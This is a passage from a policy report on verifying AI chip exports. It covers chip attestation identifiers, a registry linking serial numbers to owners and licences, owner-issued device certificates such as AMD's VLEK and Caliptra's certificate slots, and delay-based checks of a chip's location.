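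The verifier needs these codes to request the right file, so it probably reads them from the signed report, as it does the VBIOS version. If so, the report has enough information to distinguish an H200 from some other Hopper products, but the verifier leaves it out of its result. NVIDIA's claims list has no field for the codes. Kostal and colleagues' draft has an optional claim for each file's identifier, which could restore the codes if NVIDIA puts the full file name there.

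A regulator could settle this by asking NVIDIA for a table of codes and products, and testing it on an H100, an H200 and an H20. If the codes work, changing the verifier's software would be enough to add the exact product to its results. The test is worthwhile because, in the draft's sample, the GPU's hwmodel decodes to "GH100", a Hopper die, while its measurements are labelled "GB100", a Blackwell die.

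PCI identifiers are another possibility. A device gives these numbers to its host machine so that the host can load the right driver, and different GPU products generally have different ones. NVIDIA's signed files for ConnectX-7 network cards contain a PCI identifier, but the GPU claims list doesn't. An inspector could still read the number through the host machine, but would then have to trust software that the operator controls.

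Like NVIDIA's die name, AMD's productName doesn't identify the retail model, since "Milan-B0" covers many retail processors. Intel's FMSPC doesn't either, because the "model" in that code is a processor design that Intel sells as many products with different speeds and numbers of cores. These gaps matter less than NVIDIA's because the Chip Security Act excludes server processors. If a later law covered them, officials would need the makers' records to match a chip identifier to a retail model.

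## Recording sale, owner and licence in a registry keyed to the chip identifier

Most of the facts missing from the certificates are already in records such as invoices, export licences and data centre inventories. A registry would link those records to the chip identifier. It would not require redesigning chips, and it could include chips already in use.

### Who has proposed a registry

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a "chip owner directory" as part of a system for detecting large AI training runs that break agreed rules. Inspectors would need to know which chips each owner had in order to examine a random sample of them. Monitoring would start at the factories, because fewer than two dozen worldwide could make suitable chips in 2023. If a part-finished chip went missing, its most recent holder would be responsible. Once a chip reached its final owner,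 its unique number would go into the directory, and the entry would need updating if the chip was resold or damaged.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) described an international registry to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. They thought governments should first address its effects on people's privacy, perhaps by tracking only the kinds or quantities of chips that individuals rarely buy.

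Both works were about AI governance in general. For export controls, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) credits Fist and Grunewald with proposing in 2023 that chip owners report possession, transfer and decommissioning. Later proposals mostly add ways to check the reports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip and auditing the register at random. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also proposes recording each chip's declared use and having certified third parties audit large data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates a registry as feasible in the near term and compares it to governments' accounts of nuclear material.

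*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for the United States. BIS would keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners, and ask for randomly chosen chips. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship each one to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A company that had sold a chip to someone in China would struggle to get it back in time.

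Avellar and Grunewald's registry uses serial numbers, which someone can peel off one machine and stick on another. Using the chip identifier as the main key would make such relabelling much less useful, but invoices and shipping papers don't normally contain chip identifiers.

### What each record needs to contain

A minimal record could have these fields.

| Field | What goes in it | Who can supply it |
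|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | hwID, PPID or ueid | Maker |
| Board and server serial numbers | The numbers on labels and invoices | Maker and server builder |
| Product | The exact product, such as "H200" | Maker |
| Seller and buyer | Legal names and company registration numbers | Both parties |
| Licence | The licence number, or the exception the exporter relied on | Exporter, with confirmation from BIS |
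| Declared site | The address where the buyer says the chip will be | Buyer |
| Status | In stock, in transit, in service, in repair, missing or scrapped | Current holder |
| Date and source of each entry | Who made the entry, when, and on what evidence | Whoever runs the registry |

For NVIDIA GPUs, the registry should also store a fingerprint of the device identity key, since NVIDIA doesn't document whether the ueid is permanent. The product field would distinguish an H20 from an H100, which share a die name, provided that NVIDIA, not the exporter, fills it in.

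The last field matters most to an investigator, because "in service in Johor" could mean that an inspector saw the chip there last week or that the buyer typed it into a form two years ago. New entries should never overwrite old ones, because if a buyer declares one site in March and another in June, both declarations are evidence.

The licence field will be filled in more often than it would have been a year ago. Since 19 November 2026, exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have needed a licence, unless the recipient is a qualifying US-headquartered company and the exporter reports the transaction (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

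### From manufacture to scrapping

The best time to enrol a GPU is at manufacture, when NVIDIA installs the chip's key and signs its device identity certificate. An auditor could then compare the number of records with the number of certificates. Enrolment at first sale would mean less work for factories, but a GPU that disappeared before then would have no record. Thieves target such shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Six pallets of Nvidia GPUs worth $11.4 million stolen in California* reports a theft that involved a truck passed off as a food transport company's.

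For each transfer, the seller enters the buyer's name and the buyer confirms receipt. The seller remains responsible until the buyer confirms, so it has a reason to follow up with a buyer who doesn't reply. A GPU in a crate can't sign anything, so the first confirmation has to rely on labels. The registry could then give the buyer, say, 60 days to install the GPU and return a report signed by the GPU that contains a random number from the registry.

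Repairs break the recorded link between a server's serial number and its ch identifiers, because the server keeps its serial number when a technician replaces one of its GPUs. The failed GPU may be unable to sign a report, which leaves only its printed serial number to identify it, and that can wear off. TechSpot's *Nvidia rejects RTX 5090 warranty claim because the card's serial number faded* (2026) describes this happening to a consumer graphics card.

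An owner could also report a GPU as broken when it has in fact been diverted to Shenzhen. The registry should therefore record a replacement only when the maker or an approved repairer confirms that it has the old part. Normal failure rates can help identify false reports. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, whose operators physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. A company that reported failures at ten times that rate would warrant an inspection.

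A resale follows the same procedure as the first sale, except that the new buyer may need its own licence and the seller may be a liquidator who knows nothing about export controls. A takeover of the company that owns the chips is harder to detect. The chips still belong to the same company, so nobody reports a transfer, even if the new parent is in China. BIS would have to find out by regularly looking up the owner's registration number in company registers.

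When a chip goes missing, the holder reports it and the maker can put the chip's certificate on hold. A later check through the maker's service could then reveal that someone was using the chip. Shavit proposes that the authorities investigate any owner who loses many chips.

The registry should require physical proof that a GPU has been scrapped, because otherwise an owner could report 100 GPUs as scrapped and sell them. It should also keep each GPU's record permanently. If a GPU recorded as scrapped signs a report five years later, either it was never destroyed or someone had copied its key.

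### Linking serial numbers to chip identifiers

A customs officer who opens a crate finds a serial number on a label, while a verifier who checks a GPU over the internet gets a ueid. Nobody can calculate one from the other, so the registry needs a table that matches them. Several companies each hold some of the entries.

| Link | Who is likely to have it | When they can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier to board serial number | GPU maker or its contract manufacturer | When it tests the finished board |
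| Board to server serial number | Server builder | When it assembles the server |
| Server serial number to buyer | Server builder, distributor or reseller | At each sale |
| Server serial number to site | Data centre operator | At installation |

NVIDIA doesn't publish a table of the first kind. It or its contractors probably have the data, since they install the key and label the board, but a regulator should confirm this before relying on it. One row of an invoice can cover many chips, such as the eight GPUs in a typical AI server or the 72 in one of NVIDIA's larger racks.

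The first two links should be fairly easy to collect because few companies are involved. Avellar and Grunewald name five server builders (Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE) and three major distributors. Below the distributors are many small resellers around the world, and the paper trail usually becomes hard to follow at that level. Intel's registration service already links the server processors in a multi-socket machine to each other, but not to a label or an invoice.

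Existing records can link a server to its buyer but may not show where it went next. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs was in a Shanghai data centre, based on serial numbers in Chinese documents. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) identifies the product as a GB300 NVL72 rack. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), Bloomberg published on a Friday, and by Monday Gigabyte had matched the numbers to a sale to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 but didn't know how the hardware had got to China.

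Gigabyte could link a server to its buyer within a weekend, but it had no record of what happened after the sale. A registry would have required the Malaysian customer to declare a site, obtain signed reports from the GPUs and report any resale. The customer could have lied at each step, but investigators would have had dated statements to check, and perhaps a missed deadline to follow up months before a journalist found the rack.

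Serial numbers alone are poor evidence that a machine is present. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a group diverted servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that posed as the end user. To satisfy auditors, the group allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an audit in August 2025. Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that one defendant has pleaded guilty and that Super Micro's co-founder denies the charges.

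Those stickers would have matched a registry of serial numbers, but a replica that doesn't work can't sign a report. If the auditors had chosen 20 servers, plugged them in and requested signatures, the dummies would have failed, and signatures from other machines would have had the wrong chip identifiers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and a signed report from a powered-on chip as confirmation. This takes longer, and the auditor needs the table that links serial numbers to chip identifiers.

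### Enrolling chips already sold

A registry that began with next year's chips would omit every chip smuggled so far. Far more AI chips are in use now than in 2023, when Shavit warned that hundreds of thousands were already deployed, that many lacked the necessary security features and that governments might be unable even to locate some of them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests working from both ends. Owners would have to report their chips, and the authorities would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server builders to see whether the reports were complete. Applied to chip identifiers, the process might look like this:

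1. NVIDIA supplies the identifier, board serial number and first buyer of every GPU in the covered product lines.
2. Server builders add the server serial numbers and their own customers.
3. Owners declare what they have, with a signed report from each GPU that can produce one.
4. Whoever runs the registry matches the three sets and lists the GPUs that nobody has claimed.

For the third step, owners could use nvidia-smi, a program that comes with NVIDIA's driver. It displays a board's serial number next to the GPU's UUID, the older identifier that appeared in some early attestation results. An owner could run it alongside an attestation check and submit both outputs. However, the attestation signature covers the ueid but not the board's serial number, so a dishonest owner could pair a real GPU with a false serial number. Checking the pair against NVIDIA's factory records would expose the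 mismatch. NVIDIA might also be able to update the firmware to include the board's serial number in the signed report, so that linking the GPU to its board would no longer depend on anyone's records.

The registry would have to use serial numbers and inspection to enrol older GPUs that can't sign reports, and note in the source field that this evidence is weaker.

A list of unclaimed GPUs would be useful even though smugglers won't enrol their chips. Suppose NVIDIA's records show that 10,000 GPUs went to customers of one distributor and that owners have claimed 9,200 of them. Some of the other 800 will be broken or belong to owners who ignored the letter asking them to enrol. If 600 of the 800 went to the same reseller, an investigator could start there.

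Owners outside the United States might see no reason to respond. The maker has more influence over them than BIS does, because they want its software, repairs and next generation of chips. NVIDIA has begun to use this influence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool. NVIDIA could presumably use the tool to list the GPUs each one operates.

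### False declarations, secrecy and cost

The most serious objection is that a registry contains whatever people declare, so it would have accepted the names given in two alleged smuggling cases. In October 2026 federal authorities arrested the owner of a California company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The conspirators allegedly submitted false documents naming permissible end users and destinations (Kovar 2026, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*). EconoTimes describes another prosecution in which the buyer on paper was Janford Realtor, a property company that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal.

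A cross-check could have shown that an estate agent was buying data-centre GPUs. Avellar and Grunewald include this kind of check among their methods but rate its effectiveness as low, along with that of checks on export documents. They rate on-site inspections and random return requests as high. A registry makes both more useful, since inspectors need to know which chips should be on a site. Without such inspections and requests, a registry will probably deter few smugglers.

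Making the latest holder responsible doesn't help much if the holder is a shell company that has since disappeared, so it is better to hold the seller responsible. Avellar and Grunewald write that under current US law, NVIDIA and the server builders aren't liable for what happens after a reseller takes over, unless they knew that the reseller intended to divert the chips. But exporters must inquire when they see red flags, and they may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. If a seller could see that a customer's last 500 GPUs had never come into service, it would struggle to claim ignorance when shipping 500 more.

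Companies also have a legitimate interest in secrecy, because a complete registry would show how many GPUs each AI company has and when it bought them. Governments already hold some of this information. Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically, and BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can see the filings, but the public can't. A registry could restrict access further, for example by showing a customs officer who enters an identifier only whether the chip may leave the country, and not the owner's other purchases. These restrictions wouldn't prevent a leak, and a leaked registry would reveal much more than a leaked folder of invoices.

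The burden would fall on both companies and the government. CSIS expects chip security rules in general to burden companies with audits, incident response and extra work for their legal and sales teams. However, data centres already keep inventories, and those with BIS's "validated end user" status must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. BIS may have more trouble than companies in handling the extra work. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully make up the shortfall. Return requests would also require secure storage and trained staff at embassies, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

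No party is an obvious choice to run the registry. BIS has legal powers over exporters, but it would depend on foreign governments for records of later sales. Shavit's international consortium would be more acceptable to other countries but much slower to set up. NVIDIA has the best data and direct contact with its customers, but it profits from every sale that a stricter check would block. Its new compliance chief will report to the chief executive and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*), but this does not replace outside oversight. As a compromise, makers could keep the table of identifiers and serial numbers and BIS could keep the records of owners and licences, with auditors able to query both.

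### The comparison with mobile phones

Mobile phones have had a similar system for decades. Each phone has a 15-digit number called an IMEI, and the first eight digits identify the model. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, allocates those eight digits and runs a shared list of lost and stolen phones. When a phone tries to connect, the network can look up its IMEI and refuse service.

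This works reasonably well where every network takes part. In December 2025 the Indian government, which runs a central register, said it had blocked about 4.2 million lost or stolen phones, traced about 2.6 million and returned more than 700,000 to their owners, or roughly one in six of those blocked.

Blocking phones by IMEI works less well against people who can alter the number or send the phone abroad. In 2020, police in the Indian city of Meerut found more than 13,000 phones with the same IMEI. London's Metropolitan Police said in October 2025 that it had broken up a gang suspected of sending up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. Many Chinese networks reportedly don't use the shared list of blocked phones, so a phone blocked in London can still work in China.

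Copied identifiers would be less of a problem for a chip registry than for the IMEI system. A phone just reports its IMEI, but a GPU proves its identity with a signature, so copying its identifier would require extracting a key from the silicon.

Chips are harder in other respects. A phone is of little use without a network, so its user has to submit to the check every day, whereas a GPU can train a model without any connection outside the building. Phone theft victims also want to report the theft, but the registered owner of a smuggled chip may be the one who sold it. A chip registry would therefore need to make owners identify their chips at other points, such as repairs, warranty claims, software downloads and sales of used equipment, which occur much less often than phone calls.

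### When 980 of 1,000 registered GPUs answer

Suppose the registry lists 1,000 GPUs at one company's data centre in Malaysia. The regulator sends each a different random number, and 980 return valid reports with 980 different chip identifiers, all of them in the registry.

If nobody has copied any keys, the regulator knows that those 980 GPUs still exist, that they work and that whoever controls them can relay messages to the regulator. So the company can't have replaced them with dummies or counted the same GPU twice. But it may have sold 100 of them to a buyer in China who agreed to keep answering, so the illegal GPUs could easily be among the 980.

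The 20 silent GPUs may be idle. CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so silence is not reliable evidence of diversion. Hardware failure alone is an unlikely explanation. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 1,000 GPUs would need four or five replacements a year, so 20 failures would take more than four years.

If the registry shows that 16 of the 20 belong to two eight-GPU servers, the regulator should ask about two servers instead of 16 separate faults. It should also compare the list with earlier months' lists. Seeing the same 20 for three months suggests that they are gone, whereas routine maintenance is the likelier explanation if the 20 are different each month. Since there are only 20, an inspector can ask to see every one.

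The 980 are too many to examine individually, so the inspector would check a random sample in person. The chance that a sample of *n* from *N* GPUs misses all *K* absent ones is

(N − K)/N × (N − K − 1)/(N − 1) × … , with *n* terms in all.

For a very large fleet with a share *m* missing, this is close to (1 − m)ⁿ. To find at least one absent GPU with probability *p*, the inspector must sample at least ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − m) GPUs. Shavit's formula for catching illicit training runs has the same form, with an extra factor for the chance that an inspected chip has saved any evidence. For a 95% chance of detection, the sample sizes are as follows.

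| Share of GPUs missing | Sample from 1,000 GPUs | Sample from a very large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 29 |
| 5% | 57 | 59 |
| 2% | 138 | 149 |
| 1% | 258 | 299 |

The sample size depends far more on the share of GPUs missing than on the size of the fleet, so checking a company with 100,000 GPUs for a 5% loss takes hardly more work than checking one with 1,000. Smaller losses require larger samples. For the 980 GPUs that responded, a sample of 57 would again be enough to detect a 5% loss. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so this would take about three weeks.

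Repeating the check makes it more likely to detect missing GPUs. If 1% of 1,000 GPUs are missing, a sample of 57 has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. With a fresh sample every month, the chance rises to 97% after six months if the missing GPUs stay missing. The company must not learn in advance which GPUs the inspector will choose, or it could borrow those back.

Sampling from the registry can't reveal GPUs that were never in it. To find those, the inspector has to choose racks at random, have the GPUs in them produce signatures, and look up their identifiers in the registry.

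## Adding an owner's or operator's certificate to the device

A registry helps only people who can query it. An owner certificate puts some of the same information in a signed file that anyone can check along with the chip's attestation report. The chip's owner, its operator or an authority issues this certificate after the maker sells the chip. It covers a key inside the chip, as the maker's certificate does, and the maker's certificate remains valid.

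### Maker-issued and locally issued identities

Network engineers have had a version of this since at least 2009. Under IEEE's *802.1AR*, a standard for identifying devices on local networks, the manufacturer gives each device an initial identity (IDevID) and protects it from modification. A network administrator can later add locally significant identities (LDevIDs), which may contain extra information for the administrator's own purposes.

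Pfaff's *Secure Device Identity Profile* explains that an IDevID reflects what the manufacturer knows at production, so it can't contain facts about the device's deployment, such as its network address. Those facts can go in an LDevID, which is issued locally. A buyer's name, an export licence number and a data centre's address are also facts about deployment, so they belong in an LDevID too.

The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2020) apply the distinction between initial and local identities to chips that derive their keys from a built-in secret and their firmware. The manufacturer must certify the initial identity, and a local identity's certificate must lead back to the owner's certificate authority. The two kinds of certificate contain different codes so that a verifier can tell them apart. Encryption Consulting, a security company, dates a newer version of the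 profiles to April 2025.

The 2020 profiles also advise verifiers not to take claims from a certificate's subject or issuer name. Verifiers that follow this advice will ignore an owner's name placed in either field, so a scheme should put it in an extension with a defined meaning.

### How an owner certifies a chip's key

A draft specification from the Open Compute Project describes how a data-centre operator can add its own certificate to a device. Its contributors, who work for AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, give operational reasons for doing so. An operator with chips from many makers can check them all against its own root key. If someone later steals a maker's signing key, the operator can still trust the chips it has already certified.

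CHIPS Alliance's *In-field Provisioning and Management of SPDM Certificate Slots* applies the draft to Caliptra, an open-source design for the security block inside a chip. Its messages use SPDM, a standard protocol for requesting certificates and measurements from a server's components. The device stores each certificate chain in a numbered slot. The procedure is roughly as follows.

1. The owner's software checks the device against the maker's certificate chain, which is in slot 0.

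2. The software asks which keys the device has and which slot is for the owner.

3. The software sends a random number and asks the device for a certificate signing request, a message containing the public key that the owner will certify. The device returns the request inside a token that it signs with another of its keys.

4. The owner checks the token's signature and random number, then issues a certificate for the public key.

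5. The owner sends the certificate to the device, which stores it in slot 2.

6. The owner reads the certificate back to confirm that the device stored it correctly.

7. From then on, a verifier that wants the owner's certificate asks for slot 2 when it requests an attestation report, and checks the chain against the owner's root key.

The token in the third step closes a gap in the existing SPDM command. An ordinary signing request has only one signature, made with the private key that matches the public key in the request. This shows that someone holds the private key, but they could have generated it on a laptop. The token adds a second signature from a key that the maker's certificate chain already covers, so the owner knows that the new key is in a genuine device.

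The draft is unfinished. The sections on discovering a device's keys and on confidential computing are empty, and those on storing a certificate and requesting a particular slot are only a sentence or so long. The empty section on confidential computing matters for GPUs because operators may have to turn that mode on before a GPU can attest. Revocation is also outside the draft's scope, so every issuer needs its own way to withdraw a certificate.

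By default, Caliptra reserves slot 0 for the maker, slot 2 for the owner and slot 3 for a tenant, such as a company that leases the machine. The owner and the tenant can each issue a certificate from their own root. Regulators have no slot, but slot 1 is free, and a maker could reserve it for a regulator.

CHIPS Alliance warns that without access control on a slot, an attacker could install a false certificate or wear out the memory by writing to it repeatedly. Caliptra therefore requires authorisation from the party the slot belongs to. If a regulator's certificate were in the owner's slot, the owner could presumably overwrite it but couldn't forge a replacement. A verifier would then need a rule for chips that have no regulator's certificate, such as treating them as unlicensed until the owner shows otherwise.

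### Which products accept these certificates

NVIDIA supports customer certificates on some of its network parts. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* and *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describe a factory chain in slot 0 and room for customers' chains in other slots, and ConnectX-8 has the same arrangement. But NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) rules out certificates from other issuers on its external root-of-trust chips, which are separate security chips in a server. According to NVIDIA, the management interface for these chips also fetches only slot 0, and software written that way would miss an owner's certificate on a part that had one.

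NVIDIA doesn't appear to have said publicly whether customers can add certificates to its GPUs. It offers the feature on the network parts but not on the root-of-trust chips, so a scheme designer would have to ask NVIDIA or test each product.

However, an owner certificate doesn't have to be stored on the chip. The Open Compute Project's contributors consider storage on the device the most practical option in many cases, but they note that issuers could distribute certificates in other ways. For an H100, an authority could proceed like this:

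1. It obtains the GPU's certificate chain and a fresh attestation report.
2. It confirms that the report's signatures lead back to the GPU's device identity key.
3. It issues its own certificate for that same public key.
4. It gives the certificate to the owner or publishes it.

A verifier could then follow the signatures from any later report to the device identity key, and from there to both NVIDIA's root and the authority's. The GPU wouldn't have to change, but this would need new verification software, because the results from NVIDIA's verifier don't include the GPU's certificates.

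*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for processors, in which an organisation signs an X.509 endorsement tied to a chip identifier. The same format works for Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA. The endorsement is meant to counter physical attacks by letting a remote user check that a chip belongs to an organisation they trust. Tying it to the identifier makes sense on AMD processors because their public keys change with every security update.

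### The cloud provider's name in AMD's VLEK certificate

AMD already issues a certificate that names a chip's operator. AMD processors normally sign attestation reports with a key called the VCEK, but they can use a Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) instead. According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), the VLEK certificate has a csp_id field, which identifies a cloud service provider. It has no hwID field, so it doesn't identify the chip. Most of the other fields are the same as in a VCEK certificate.

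| | VCEK | VLEK |
|---|---|---|
| Where the key comes from | A secret in one processor | A secret that AMD keeps for one provider and product family |
| What the certificate identifies | The processor (hwID) | The provider (csp_id) |
| Which processors share the key | None | The provider's processors in that family with the same firmware versions |
| Where AWS uses it | Servers reserved for one customer | Servers that several customers share |

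To get a VLEK, the provider connects to AMD's key service and names a processor by its chip identifier. AMD takes the csp_id from the certificate the provider's computer presents when it connects. According to AMD's firmware specification, the service then calculates the key material and encrypts it so that only the named processor can decrypt it. The provider loads the encrypted file onto the processor.

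The division in the table's last row comes from AWS's *AMD SEV-SNP for Amazon EC2 instances*. enclaive, a confidential-computing company, found that Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud use the VCEK instead. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains that some providers want an alternative to the VCEK so that customers can't recognise individual chips. Hiding a chip's identity matters less on a reserved server, because the customer already has the whole machine.

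With a VLEK, AMD vouches to a regulator for the operator's name, which no VCEK certificate contains, but the regulator can no longer count chips. If the reports also leave out the chip identifier, 1,000 valid VLEK reports could come from 1,000 processors or from just one. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT*, a 2025 draft standard by Glaze of Google, therefore separates attestation "by chip" from attestation "by CSP" and forbids verifiers from classifying a VLEK report as "by chip". The shared key also makes theft more serious, since someone who extracted it from one processor could sign reports as any of the provider's processors in that family with the same firmware versions.

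The csp_id shows that the provider requested a key for the processor, but that doesn't prove ownership either, because the provider might be leasing the processor. A provider could also sell a server with a saved copy of the encrypted file. The copy would presumably still work on that processor, and the buyer's reports would then name the old provider. New firmware requires a new key from AMD, but the buyer could keep the old firmware.

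Still, AMD's service receives the operator's identity and the chip identifier in the same request. If AMD keeps these requests, it has a record of which provider requested a key for which processor. AMD could also add csp_id to the VCEK certificate, which would then identify both the chip and its operator. AMD would have to change its service and authenticate the operator before issuing the certificate, but it would not need new silicon. To keep the chip identifier from cloud customers, AMD could give these certificates only to regulators.

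### Who signs the certificate

Suppose a company in Malaysia issues certificates for its 1,000 GPUs, each stating the company's name and a site in Johor. The certificates let the company's verifiers distinguish its GPUs from anyone else's. To a regulator, they prove only that someone with the company's signing key made this statement about these GPUs. A front company could make the same statement. The signature makes the statement hard to deny later, which could help a prosecutor.

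A different signer can vouch for different facts.

| Signer | What it can know at first hand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Its own purchases and sites | May be the party that is lying |
| Seller or server builder | Who bought the machine from it | Doesn't see later sales |
| Chip maker | The chip's identity, and who asks it for keys or support | Profits from sales |
| Licensed auditor | What it saw during a visit | The owner may be paying it |
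| Regulator | The licence and its conditions | Relies on documents unless it inspects |

If BIS signed a certificate linking a GPU to a licence, the certificate would be only as reliable as the checks BIS made first. BIS would have to read the sales contract, look up the buyer's parent company and compare the declared site with the licence. The cryptography would stop anyone from altering the result or moving it to another GPU, but it would not improve the checks themselves.

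An authority that issues certificates over the internet also can't be sure who has the chip, because the applicant could relay the request to a GPU it had already sold. An auditor can avoid this problem by connecting to the GPU in the data centre and issuing the certificate there, but this requires a visit.

A certificate signed by an authority is easier to check than a registry entry. For example, a repair shop in Singapore could check a GPU's licence certificate without an account on a government database. To protect privacy, the certificate could contain only a licence number, which officials could look up.

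Whoever controls the authority's signing key can make any chip look licensed. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about signed computing licences, and lists a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of stakeholders as possible holders of the key. If a group held the key, a minimum number of members would have to agree to each signature. That guards against one corrupt official but slows routine renewals, so a scheme might require this only for the root key.

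These certificates only give a verifier information, and a chip works normally without one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a stronger kind of licence, a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. When the chip has used up that amount, it shuts down or slows down until the operator gets a new licence. The chip has to enforce such a licence, and the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act doesn't direct the Secretary to require chips to do so.

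### Resale and out-of-date certificates

Suppose an authority issues the Malaysian company one-year certificates for 1,000 GPUs in January, and the company secretly sells the GPUs in April. A verifier that checks only signatures and dates would accept the certificates until the following January, wherever the GPUs were.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes updating a registry after each sale. A signed certificate can't be edited, so after a sale the authority has to revoke the old certificate and issue a new one, and verifiers have to check for the revocation. The authority also has to learn about the sale, which an illegal seller won't report.

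The Open Compute Project's draft describes another way for a certificate to stop working, called deactivation. When an input to a chip's key, such as the chip's firmware, changes and produces a different key, a certificate for the old key no longer matches. This requires no list and no decision by the issuer. Only revocation or expiry ends a certificate permanently, but a deactivated certificate works again if the input returns to its earlier value, because that restores the old key.

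A sale alone doesn't trigger deactivation, because it changes none of the inputs. The changes that do trigger it depend on which key the issuer certified. Caliptra's keys illustrate the options.

| Key in the certificate | What deactivates the certificate | Effect of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Initial identity key | Nothing, because the key is permanent | None |
| Local identity key | New random data, which an owner can program into the chip's fuses | None, unless the buyer programs new data |
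| Key tied to the first replaceable firmware | A change to that firmware or to the owner's configuration | None, unless the buyer changes either |

The third key suits a tenant who wants to know that nobody has changed the machine since the lease began. It would be a poor choice for an export licence, because a routine update could deactivate the certificates of an honest owner's entire fleet at once. The permanent key, combined with a short validity period, is better for a licence.

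If certificates lasted 30 days, 100,000 GPUs would need about 3,300 renewals a day, which software could handle. After a secret sale, an out-of-date certificate would stay in use for 15 days on average and 30 at most, provided that the authority refused to renew it. But the authority would have no reason to refuse if the seller kept applying and the buyer's GPUs kept responding. Still, the seller would have to sign a new false statement every month, and the buyer would have to keep the GPUs reachable.

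A change in the owner's keys could be a better sign of a sale. Device Ownership Transfer, an Open Compute Project proposal by Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA, lets an owner install a key so that the device accepts only firmware the owner has signed. An owner who locks the key in place has to unlock it before a buyer can install another. The device treats whoever installs the first key as the owner, even a thief, because it doesn't check who bought it.

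Hillier and Zhang recommend including the owner's keys and the lock status in attestation data. A verifier could then notice that the key had changed since the last report and ask the registered owner why. A buyer could avoid detection by leaving the seller's key in place, but would then depend on the seller to sign every firmware update.

The proposal also lets the maker clear a locked device during repair, in case the owner has lost the unlocking key, although makers can let owners turn this option off. A liquidator selling a bankrupt company's servers might need the maker to do this. A regulator could ask makers to record each request, since a request to clear another company's key may mean that the chip has changed hands.

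## Finding out where the chip is

An owner certificate that places a GPU in Johor goes out of date as soon as someone moves the server. A registry is easier to update, but it records only the last site that the owner declared or an inspector visited.

A live check can provide evidence of where the chip is now. A server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply, so the chip doesn't have to determine its own position. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. This method is called delay-based or ping-based location verification. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argued for using it against chip smuggling.

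### How a timed reply limits the distance

The timing servers are called landmarks. A check would work roughly as follows.

1. A landmark sends a new random number to the server that contains the GPU and starts a timer.
2. The server's CPU passes the number to the GPU, which normally has no internet connection of its own.
3. The GPU signs the number, and the CPU sends the signature back.
4. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature against the GPU's certificate chain.
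5. The landmark repeats the exchange, perhaps 20 times, and keeps the shortest time, since congestion can only make a reply slower.
6. The verifier converts that time into a maximum distance and draws a circle of that radius around the landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows for at most 100 km of distance:

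maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. Suppose the landmark is in Johor. The southern tip of Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is a little over 1,900 km away, so a reply within 19 ms would rule out mainland China.

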